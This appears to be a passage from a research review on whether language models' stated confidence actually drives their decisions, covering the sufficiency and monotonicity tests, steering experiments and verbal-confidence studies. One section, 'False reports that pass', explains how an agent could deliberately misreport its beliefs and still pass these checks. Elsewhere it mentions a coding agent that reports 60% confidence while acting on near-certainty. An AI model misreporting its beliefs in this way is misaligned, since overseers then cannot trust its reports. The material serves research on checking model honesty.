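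An agent can be badly overconfident and still act on its stated beliefs. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) illustrates this with a version of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces after giving each more than a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was royal. Other models did better, but on small samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 with a higher output limit.

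These captures are evidence of false beliefs, not of a gap between belief and action, because a player who thinks a piece is probably royal should capture it. Joshi also found that on turns when Flash-Lite had named at least two possible royal pieces, 67 of its 91 captures (73.6%) were of pieces it had not named. But players also capture pieces for ordinary tactical reasons, so these moves don't contradict the stated beliefs. The study's design can't rule out that different priorities explain them.

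A follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), provides a better test. Joshi asked for the move and the probabilities separately, then examined turns on which the model could win immediately by capturing the royal piece and had given that piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. Three newer models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6) took the win on 204 of 232 such turns, or 88%. In the earlier games, Flash-Lite took it on one of six such turns.

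Different priorities do not explain well why a model would miss an immediate win. The high success rate suggests that the newer models' moves and reports usually agree, at least when the report is right. The analysis leaves out turns when the model was confident about the wrong piece.

The follow-up also limits what we can conclude from the 62 captures. The newer models' probabilities were more accurate than a uniform guess over the remaining pieces, and Flash-Lite's were less accurate. Even Flash-Lite's disadvantage in Brier score shrank from 0.053 to 0.010 on the same day when Joshi changed six features of the test at once, including the method of eliciting beliefs.

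### Separating beliefs from values in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an agent's beliefs, values and actions separately. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. To estimate its beliefs about its situation, the researchers used probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. They used the moves the agent chose to infer how much it valued each position.

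They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated beliefs and values. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, so its actions matched its estimated beliefs better. This improvement did not come from a sharper estimate of the agent's position, because the decoded belief became less precise. On situations left out of the probes' training, the probe identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

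This method can in principle distinguish all three explanations, but the estimated values predicted moves poorly. They were right for 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time. Errors in these estimates could explain part of the gap and part of its fall.

The researchers also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but tried to move into the wall anyway. Unusual priorities probably don't explain this, since the move achieves nothing. The model seems to have had the information but not used it. However, the reports came from separate runs, and three examples are too few to establish how often this happens.

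A larger analysis tracked the agent's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes (2.1%) coincided with any of six reports about the current situation switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct.

The written reasoning had a much clearer effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that matched that reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for that prompt.

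### Forecasts based on invented evidence

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found that evidence can change what a model does while barely changing the probability it states. Aggarwal asked twelve leading models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable.

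The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a full panel of market indicators. With the full panel, the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose by only three percentage points, from 4.7 to 7.7.

In a separate test, models made forecasts 24.5% of the time when given a small set of real indicators and 37.6% of the time when given a full set. The rate was nearly the same, 36.8%, when every number in the full set was invented. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase over the small set. Four other models never made a forecast, and three almost always did.

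This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it first appears. A model that believes there is a 53% chance of a rise can forecast 53% without inconsistency. The prompt attached no penalty to a bad forecast, so the probability alone does not determine whether to forecast or decline. A detailed panel might also suggest that the client expects a forecast, in which case different priorities could explain the change.

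When Aggarwal told models to judge first whether the question was answerable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. Across the full-panel and question-only versions, they made a forecast in only 4 of the 910 cases they had called unpredictable. The instruction reduced the share of full-panel cases with a forecast from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

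This suggests that the models could recognise an unpredictable question but often didn't use that judgment unless prompted. The instruction could also have changed their priorities, or led them to make a judgment they otherwise wouldn't have made. The models could probably read the panel, because they were almost always right on questions that could be answered from similar panels.

### Whether training brings decisions into line

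None of these studies added confidence training to the models in their main tests. The models' developers may have included some, but no study compares a model's own decisions before and after such training, so the mismatches can't be attributed to it.

Moon trained two models to state better-calibrated confidence. The training mostly failed on OLMo 3 7B, which stated 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers in two of three runs. Qwen2.5-7B learned to use a wider range of numbers, and an outside rule that applied a 75% threshold to them did better than always abstaining. This shows that the numbers were useful, but not that the model used them to make decisions.

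Training models directly on when to answer or abstain also had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 to make this decision at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding a request for short replies made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

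Aggarwal had more success training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unpredictable questions. The 540 training examples mostly involved things like dice, coins and jars, but the trained model declined all 40 of the original market questions. This training was also sensitive to the prompt's format. The model declined reliably when it had room to reason before answering, but often failed to decline when it didn't. In one run with slightly fewer training examples, it gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions.

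## Tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a decision

A model that reports a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses the patient as ill may give more weight to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. Betting tests, and penalty tests like the one by Wang and colleagues, can't always rule out such explanations, because a model may not base its decisions on the payoffs stated in the prompt.

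Yamin and colleagues developed tests that don't assume any particular preferences. The tests check whether any roughly rational decision maker who really held the reported probabilities could have made the same choices.

### When choices carry more information than the report

Take 100 patients for whom a model reports a 30% chance of illness.

| Model's diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|
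| Ill | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Healthy | 60 | 6 (10%) |

Thirty of the 100 patients are ill, so the reports are perfectly calibrated. But someone who also saw the diagnoses could give much more accurate probabilities than 30% for everyone. The model seems to have used information that its reports left out, like the coding agent that always stated 60% but carried out only the safe deletions. Random choice can't explain the pattern, because 40 patients picked at random would include only about 12 who are ill.

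These reports fail a condition called sufficiency, which says that once the reported belief is known, the action reveals nothing more about the true outcome. For this task, that means

Pr(ill | report, diagnosis) = Pr(ill | report).

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency holds for a wide class of decision makers who act on the beliefs they report. Such an agent sets the probability of each action to maximise its expected utility minus a cost that depends only on those probabilities. The cost can represent random errors or a reluctance to depart from default behaviour. The details of a case affect the agent's choices only through its belief. If it holds the same belief about two patients, they therefore have the same chance of receiving each diagnosis, and any remaining variation in its choice is unrelated to whether they are ill. The result also covers agents that are especially averse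 to losses.

The proof assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Suppose a model simply prefers to diagnose older patients as ill, and older patients are ill more often. Its choices would then carry extra information about illness, whatever it believed. Yamin and colleagues argue that no observer could distinguish such a preference from a belief about illness, so they count it as part of the belief.

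An honest but imprecise report can fail too. Suppose a model correctly believes that half of a group of patients each have a 20% chance of illness and the other half each have a 40% chance, and it diagnoses illness above 30%. If it reports both chances as "about 30%", the patients it diagnoses as ill will be ill twice as often as the others. The model has only one belief about each patient, but reports it imprecisely.

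### Choices that shift with the report

A model that reports random numbers and chooses at random passes the sufficiency test, because its choices carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, monotonicity, which requires choices to shift consistently as the reported belief rises.

With two possible diagnoses, the chance of diagnosing illness must never fall as the reported probability of illness rises. If the model can also defer, deferrals may become more common and then less common as that probability rises, so the test needs a way to compare all the actions. Let d be how much more an action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average d of the model's choices must not fall as the reported probability rises.

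In the example below, d is 0 for diagnosing the patient as healthy, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing illness.

| Reported probability | Healthy | Defer | Ill | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The average rises at both steps, so these choices meet the condition even though deferrals go up and then down.

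In a real test, nobody knows the model's values of d, so the researchers search for the values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest step as large as possible. Here, setting d to about 0.71 for deferring makes both steps about 0.39. A positive result means the choices shift strictly as required. Zero means they never have to shift the wrong way but sometimes fail to shift the right way. A negative result means no preferences of this kind fit the choices.

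### What the two conditions establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that an outside observer can test in a single decision task without assuming anything about the agent's preferences. If a model's reports fail either condition, no agent in the class could hold the reported probabilities as beliefs and make the same choices. If they meet both, at least one near-rational agent could hold those beliefs and produce the same combinations of reports, choices and outcomes.

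The proof builds that agent. It takes the reported probabilities as the agent's beliefs and has the agent choose each action as often as the model does at each reported level. Monotonicity guarantees that some preferences make those choice rates optimal. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's choices match the outcomes as often as the model's do. (The constructed agent may be indifferent between some choices, which makes the class slightly wider than the original one.)

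To learn more, an observer needs further information, such as the agent's preferences, other decisions about the same cases or the model's internal activity.

### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four tasks used patient data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used a paediatric expert's probability models of fever and infant crying.

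Each task had 200 cases, which the researchers ran five times. They asked the model for the probability of the condition in one conversation and for a decision in another, so that the stated probability could not influence the decision. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The prompts didn't mention any costs.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairings of model and task. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a separate predictor to estimate who was ill, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the model's choice together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the choice reduced the predictor's squared error.

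| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Infant crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

The gap was small on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and about three times as large for Llama. In half of the pairings, the choice did not clearly improve the predictions. Heart disease was the exception, where every model's choices contained useful information that its reports lacked.

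Choices shifted strictly as required in 9 of the 16 pairings. Only one pairing, Llama on fever, clearly violated monotonicity, and by a small margin (−0.011). The other six results, including all four for diabetes, were compatible with choices that sometimes failed to shift.

One reason may be that some models hardly varied their choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied the same four conditions and found that some models deferred almost every time in some settings. If a model always makes the same choice, that choice can't shift with the report or reveal information beyond it. The small sufficiency gaps on diabetes are therefore weak evidence that the reports guide decisions.

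Llama's results on infant crying show why both conditions matter. Its choices shifted with its reports more strongly than in any other pairing, with a margin of 0.27. But on the main statistical test, its choices also contained the most information missing from its reports.

### Why recalibration doesn't close the gap

Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the reports, replacing each number with an estimate of how often patients with similar reports were ill. Sufficiency still failed in all 16 pairings, and the estimated gap grew in 15 of them.

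This makes sense, because relabelling a number can't add information to it. In the example of 100 patients, the reports are already calibrated, so recalibration leaves them at 30%, and the diagnoses still separate a group with a 60% rate of illness from one with a 10% rate. The recalibration method can also merge several different reports into one value, which discards information that the choice may still contain.

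For the same reason, confidence training that only teaches a model to state lower numbers would not close the sufficiency gap. Training that also raises AUROC could narrow the gap if the model's decisions already used the information that training adds to the reports.

Noise may also explain some of the gap. When the researchers repeated the same question, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 typically varied by about 9 to 11 percentage points. If a model's decisions rely on a steadier estimate than any one report, its choices will contain information that a single report lacks. Averaging the five reports for each case before running the test would show how much of the gap remains.

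### False reports that pass

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

The deception can be simple. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it believes, giving 30% when it believes 60% and 40% when it believes 80%. Anyone who knew this rule could work out the belief from the report, so the choices would add no information about it. The choices would also shift in the right direction. To an observer, the model would seem to put unusual weight on avoiding a missed illness. Confidence training that rewarded modest numbers could produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive, as with the coding agent that reports 60% but acts on a belief of 99.5%.

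A perfectly accurate report can also pass when a different belief drives the choice. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each patient in a group. Half the patients are older and half younger, and 30% of each half are ill. The model diagnoses all the older patients as ill because it wrongly treats age as a further sign of illness. The diagnosis adds no information about who is ill, so the reports meet the sufficiency condition even though the model decided every case by age. If older patients are more common among those with higher reported probabilities, the choices will also meet the monotonicity condition.

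More generally, if a report equals the true chance of illness given everything the model has seen, no choice based on the same information can improve the prediction. The sufficiency test can detect when decisions use better information than the reports, but not the reverse, which confidence training could produce.

Repeating each case would help distinguish the model in the example from an agent that held the 30% belief and chose partly at random. That agent would give the same patient different diagnoses on different occasions, while the model would diagnose every older patient as ill each time.

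### Inferring one belief from many responses

Comparing several decisions about the same case can also reveal a hidden influence, because the influence is likely to affect more than one of them. Smolin and Wilder ran their 16-question test on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models assessed patients for kidney disease, judged whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was a werewolf, and predicted the results of social science experiments.

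Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, in different formats. The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these gave no decision rule, and the other 12 presented each of four decision thresholds in three equivalent ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was at least 20%, offered a bet that gained 4 points or lost 1, or told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cares only about the average result should make the same choice in all three cases.

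The researchers treated the reported probability as a noisy measurement of a single underlying belief, and assumed that the chance of acting rises with that belief. They inferred the belief from the three likelihood responses and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred it from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood responses.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. For the best models, one reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined. It was much less predictive for weak models.

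Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two underlying numbers instead of one, which barely changed how good the predictions were. If a model's reports and decisions drew on clearly different beliefs, two numbers should have predicted its responses better. This is good evidence against a large split in the tested models, at least on these tasks. It doesn't rule out two beliefs that usually agree, or a split that appears only after further confidence training.

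The strongest models also acted close to the instructed thresholds, and it made little difference whether the prompt presented the decision as a threshold, a cost or a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action, but they still became more likely to act as the inferred belief rose.

The researchers checked sufficiency as well. Their measure multiplies the share of cases in which the model acts, the share in which it doesn't, and the difference in outcome rates between the two groups. They average this over beliefs and divide by the overall outcome rate. The 100 patients reported at 30% would score

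0.4 × 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 0.40.

The average for highly capable models was below 0.05. But this test is easier than Yamin and colleagues' test, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 responses, including the decision they were testing. The result is stronger evidence for a single belief than for the accuracy of any one report.

### Beliefs that change as the model reasons

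A mismatch between a model's reported probability and its decision can arise partly because the model forms different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case. They then had the model continue each passage several times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between passages. Responses that continued the same passage also generally predicted each other better than responses that continued different passages.

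Asking for the report and the decision in separate conversations complicates the comparison, because the model may reason its way to a different belief in each. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the model reason once and then continuing from that reasoning in two branches, one for the report and one for the decision.

Putting a model's reported probability in its prompt clearly affects its decisions. Yamin and colleagues treated reported probabilities as beliefs and estimated the weights on outcomes that best explained each model's diagnoses. Together, the weights and probabilities matched 61–82% of decisions. When each model was shown its own reported probability before deciding, the match rose to 85–100%. However, the estimated weights also changed, because the models became less willing to defer. Reminding a model of its confidence can therefore change how it weighs outcomes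 as well as what information it uses.

### Regular choices with unreliable reasons

In the same study, the researchers asked the models directly what penalties they assigned to errors and deferrals. These stated penalties matched only 24–60% of the decisions, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. A model's report about its preferences can thus be much less useful than its report about a probability.

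*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found a similar gap for stated reasons. Four models, each tested with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness, and every choice involved a trade-off. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

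The researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's earlier choices, with a weight for each attribute. It predicted 80.4% of new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. But the model named the attribute that contributed most in the formula only 61.0% of the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from cases where the two largest contributions were similar. The stated and inferred reasons disagreed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute contributed much more than the others.

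Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases where the stated and inferred attributes differed, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the stated one changed it in 36%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since the models didn't always make the same choice again, but the difference suggests that the formula was usually a better guide to what mattered.

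This study concerns reasons and priorities, so it provides little direct evidence about confidence reports. It shows that a model whose choices are regular and predictable may still be unable to report accurately what produced them.

### Comparing a model before and after training

None of these tests compares the same model before and after confidence training. The closest experiment trained decisions instead. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) first asked each of six small models five times for the probability of an event and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they also told the model how bad each kind of error would be, then asked it to state the probability again and choose an action.

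This design separates two problems. A model may change its stated belief when only the stakes have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the belief it just stated. Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Their stated beliefs also moved by much more than random variation would explain.

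The researchers then trained each model to repeat its original belief and take the best action under it. This made contradictions less common for every model, including on subjects absent from the training data. But when the costs came in a form not seen in training, 16–43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief.

Because the model stated its belief and its action together, it could have learned to adjust the number to justify the action. The comparison with the original belief guards against this, and those shifts also became smaller. The experiment doesn't show what happens when developers train only the confidence report.

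Researchers could answer that question by running the tests on the same cases before and after such training. Yamin and colleagues have already used the sufficiency and monotonicity conditions to compare two ways of asking for a probability. They found that the reports fitted the models' decisions better when the question was plain than when it also specified costs. Researchers could compare reports from two versions of a model in a similar way, although the training might also change the model's decisions.

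Any such comparison must account for random variation, because a model's reports for the same case can differ even when the underlying belief hasn't changed. Suppose those reports have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected difference between one new report and the average of five old ones is then about 9 points, with no change in belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues estimate this baseline for each model and look for shifts beyond it.

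Three measurements would be especially useful:

- **The sufficiency gap.** If it shrinks while the decisions stay the same, the reports have probably taken in information that the decisions were already using. If it grows, the reports have lost some of that information, or the decisions have gained information that the reports lack.
- **The reported probability at which the model changes its decision.** Suppose a model diagnoses illness above a reported 70% before training. Afterwards it makes exactly the same diagnoses, but its reports are lower and the change comes at 45%. It could pass both conditions each time. Taken at face value, the shift would mean that the model now cares almost three times as much about missed illness relative to false alarms. If training graded only the confidence numbers, a more likely explanation is that the reports moved and the beliefs behind the decisions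 did not.
- **How well one report predicts several decisions.** Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to compare the report's predictions with those from the model's other decisions. If the report becomes a worse guide while the decisions predict each other as well as before, the report is probably drawing on something that the decisions don't use.

The last measurement could reveal a problem that the sufficiency test would miss. After training, the reports might be more accurate, and the sufficiency gap might even disappear, but the reports might also be less useful for predicting what the model will do.

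## What happens to decisions when internal confidence is altered

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence causes its decisions by changing the model's internal activity and recording what it then decides. Comparing the model's reports with its decisions can't establish a causal link. An obscure question, for example, might lower the model's confidence and separately lead it to abstain because training made it cautious about obscure subjects.

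A team at Google DeepMind ran a four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured the models' confidence on its own, then let the models abstain freely, then altered one model's internal activity to change its confidence, and finally told the models what confidence threshold to apply.

### Confidence without the option to abstain

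The researchers used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four possible answers. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B had to reply with a single number and no written reasoning.

In the first phase, each model had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers recorded a form of log-probability confidence, which was the probability the model gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate conversation, they showed the model the question and its answer, and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

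### Free abstention

The second phase added a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised the models to play safe, although every question did have one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

The researchers then fitted a curve that relates abstention to the confidence c from the first phase:

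Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(bc − a)).

The constants a and b come from the model's choices. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when c = a/b, so a/b is its implicit threshold.

| Model | Accuracy in first phase | Questions declined | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

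The thresholds come from fits that also include other features of the questions, such as difficulty, and their exact values depend on this choice. The published coefficients from a fit with confidence alone put GPT-4o's threshold near 56%. The change from abstaining to answering is gradual. A 10-percentage-point rise in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. Its effect was about ten times as large as any of theirs. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect prediction.

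### Steering Gemma's confidence

The third phase used only Gemma, because steering requires access to a model's internal activity. The researchers picked 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and 25 on which this preference was weak or absent. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets did not differ in accuracy. The researchers then subtracted the average activity on the second set from the average on the first to get a "high confidence" direction.

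They then added this direction to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while it worked on 500 other questions. The change was at most 6% of the size of the existing activity.

| Steering | Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. When steered towards high confidence, it answered nearly all of them, with about the same accuracy as in the first phase, when it could not decline. Steering seems to have changed whether Gemma answered without changing its underlying knowledge.

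### Shifted confidence or a changed rule

Someone who starts to accept more bets may have become more confident of winning or more willing to accept worse odds. To separate these two explanations in Gemma's case, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps.

One step was a shift in confidence, measured as the rise in the probability of the best real answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. The other was a change in the decision rule, which is how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence.

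The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of abstaining. Each unit of steering towards high confidence lowered this by 0.82 in total. It also shifted confidence by about 0.11, and a shift of 1 would lower the log-odds by 5.15. Multiplying the two unrounded figures gives a reduction of 0.55, or 67% of the total. The changed decision rule accounted for another 26%. (The remaining effect does not bring the total to exactly 100%, because the relationship is not linear.)

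The 67% figure is weaker evidence about belief than it looks. Gemma picks whichever of the five options has the highest probability, so the measured "shift in confidence" is close to a measure of the decision itself. The steering direction also depends on the probability of abstaining, because the researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing that probability with the probability of the best answer.

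Without steering, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 37% and abstaining 25%. Suppose steering only makes abstaining more attractive, raising its probability to 45%. The probabilities of the four answers and abstaining must add up to 100%, so the best answer falls to about 27% and Gemma abstains. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, even though the four answers' probabilities stayed in the same proportions to each other.

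The experiment is therefore good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that the signal is a belief about being right rather than an inclination to abstain. Researchers could test this by steering Gemma when it cannot abstain and checking whether its confidence in its answers still changes.

### Telling the models what threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to estimate their confidence privately and answer only if it was above a given threshold. Otherwise they were to choose an option that passed the question to an all-knowing "oracle" model. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

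All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they declined. But only DeepSeek gave confidence and the threshold about equal weight, with a one-point rise in confidence offsetting a 1.05-point rise in the threshold. The same rise in confidence offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. At 80% confidence, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

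Gemma's result depends on a prompt that the researchers selected for it, so it shows that Gemma can apply a threshold but not that it usually will. With the wording they used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not the only one that worked.

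This phase also shows why the timing of confidence measurements matters. GPT-4o's confidence during the fourth phase predicted abstention almost perfectly, and adding the threshold barely improved the prediction. The threshold instruction had already affected the model's answer probabilities, so they mostly reflected the decision to answer or abstain. It could not have affected first-phase confidence, because the model had not yet seen a threshold.

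### A good ranking with the threshold in the wrong place

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty for mistakes rose. A model can use confidence to decide which questions to decline and still decline far too few.

If a model always answers above 40% confidence and always abstains below it, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. When a wrong answer loses 10 points and a right one earns 1, the model should answer only above about 91% confidence, but it also submits answers with 70% confidence, which lose 2.3 points each on average. When a wrong answer loses only 0.1 points, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above about 9%, but it withholds answers with 30% confidence, which would have earned 0.23 points each on average.

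Steering this model's confidence from 50% to 30% would also make it abstain, so Gemma could respond to steering as it does and still ignore the stakes. Similarly, the coding agent could delete only the directories it was most confident about and still delete too many, if its threshold were 40% when the stakes called for 99%.

The fourth phase also included a stated threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues did not state one. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the models Moon tested barely responded to a stated threshold.

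### What the models' own reports add

Verbal confidence was a poor predictor of whether answers were correct. GPT-4o's verbal ratings had an AUROC of 0.55 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for its log-probability confidence. Log-probabilities also predicted correctness better than verbal ratings in the other three models.

Yet the confidence ratings helped to predict abstention in all four models. In the free-abstention phase, adding them to log-probability confidence and question features raised the measure of fit from 0.153 to 0.215 for GPT-4o and from 0.143 to 0.207 for Gemma. The gain was almost zero for DeepSeek in the fourth phase. Recalibrating the ratings did not remove the effect. The ratings contained information about whether the models would abstain that their log-probabilities did not, and little of it seemed to concern whether their answers were correct.

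The lead researcher examined this more closely in a follow-up published in June 2026. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate conversation, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to the user or abstain. The test compared how well confidence predicted whether the answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would give that answer.

Four models did this without written reasoning, on SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions with ten options. The table gives the AUROCs for SimpleQA. In the commitment columns, the AUROC is the chance that an answer the model gives has higher confidence than one it withholds.

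| Model | Verbal: correctness | Verbal: commitment | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Verbal confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in all eight pairings of model and dataset, with a median gap of 0.13. Log-probability confidence had no reliable gap overall, but had one for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

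Removing the prompt's advice to be careful cut GPT-4o's abstention on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gap for verbal confidence remained. The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 pairings with models that reasoned in writing, where the median was 0.16. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a rating gave similar results, except in two pairings on MMLU-Pro. In one of those, Gemma 4 stated 100% almost every time.

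### Whether a simple threshold explains the gap

A gap of this kind does not by itself mean that a report is about anything other than the truth. It can arise when a model honestly reports a well-calibrated belief and then applies a threshold to it. Take 40 answers:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | Commit |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | Commit |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Abstain |
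| 30% | 3 | 7 | Abstain |

Confidence predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because the decision depends only on confidence. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence ones are right. This gap of 0.24 is larger than in most of the real pairings, even though the reports are perfectly calibrated.

To address this objection, the researcher removed the part of verbal confidence that was predictable from log-probability confidence, the best available measure of the evidence for an answer. If verbal confidence were only a noisier reading of that evidence, the residual would be noise from the reporting step and should predict neither outcome. If the residual were extra evidence that the log-probabilities had missed, it should predict both.

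The part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could not predict was itself predictive of commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When the researcher did the reverse and removed the part of log-probability confidence that verbal confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both commitment (AUROC 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

The researcher concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The residual analysis rules out the simplest alternative, in which the report and the decision use the same evidence and only the report is noisy. But it doesn't rule out that the model bases both on the same mistaken belief.

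Suppose the model wrongly believes that an answer is 90% likely to be right, while its log-probabilities suggest 50%. It reports 90% and commits. The residual then contains the model's error, which helps to predict the decision but not whether the answer is right. A readiness to commit would produce the same result. The similarity of the two prompts could also contribute, since both showed the model its own answer and asked the model to judge it, while the log-probabilities came from earlier, when it chose the answer.

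On either interpretation, the untrained reports are connected to the decisions in a way that they are not connected to the facts. This is the opposite of a report that is accurate but no longer connected to the AI's actions.

### Steering along the report's own direction

The follow-up also looked for this shared factor inside Gemma 4. A probe that read the model's activity just after it answered, before it was shown the option to abstain, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later commit. A similar probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, and the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activity.

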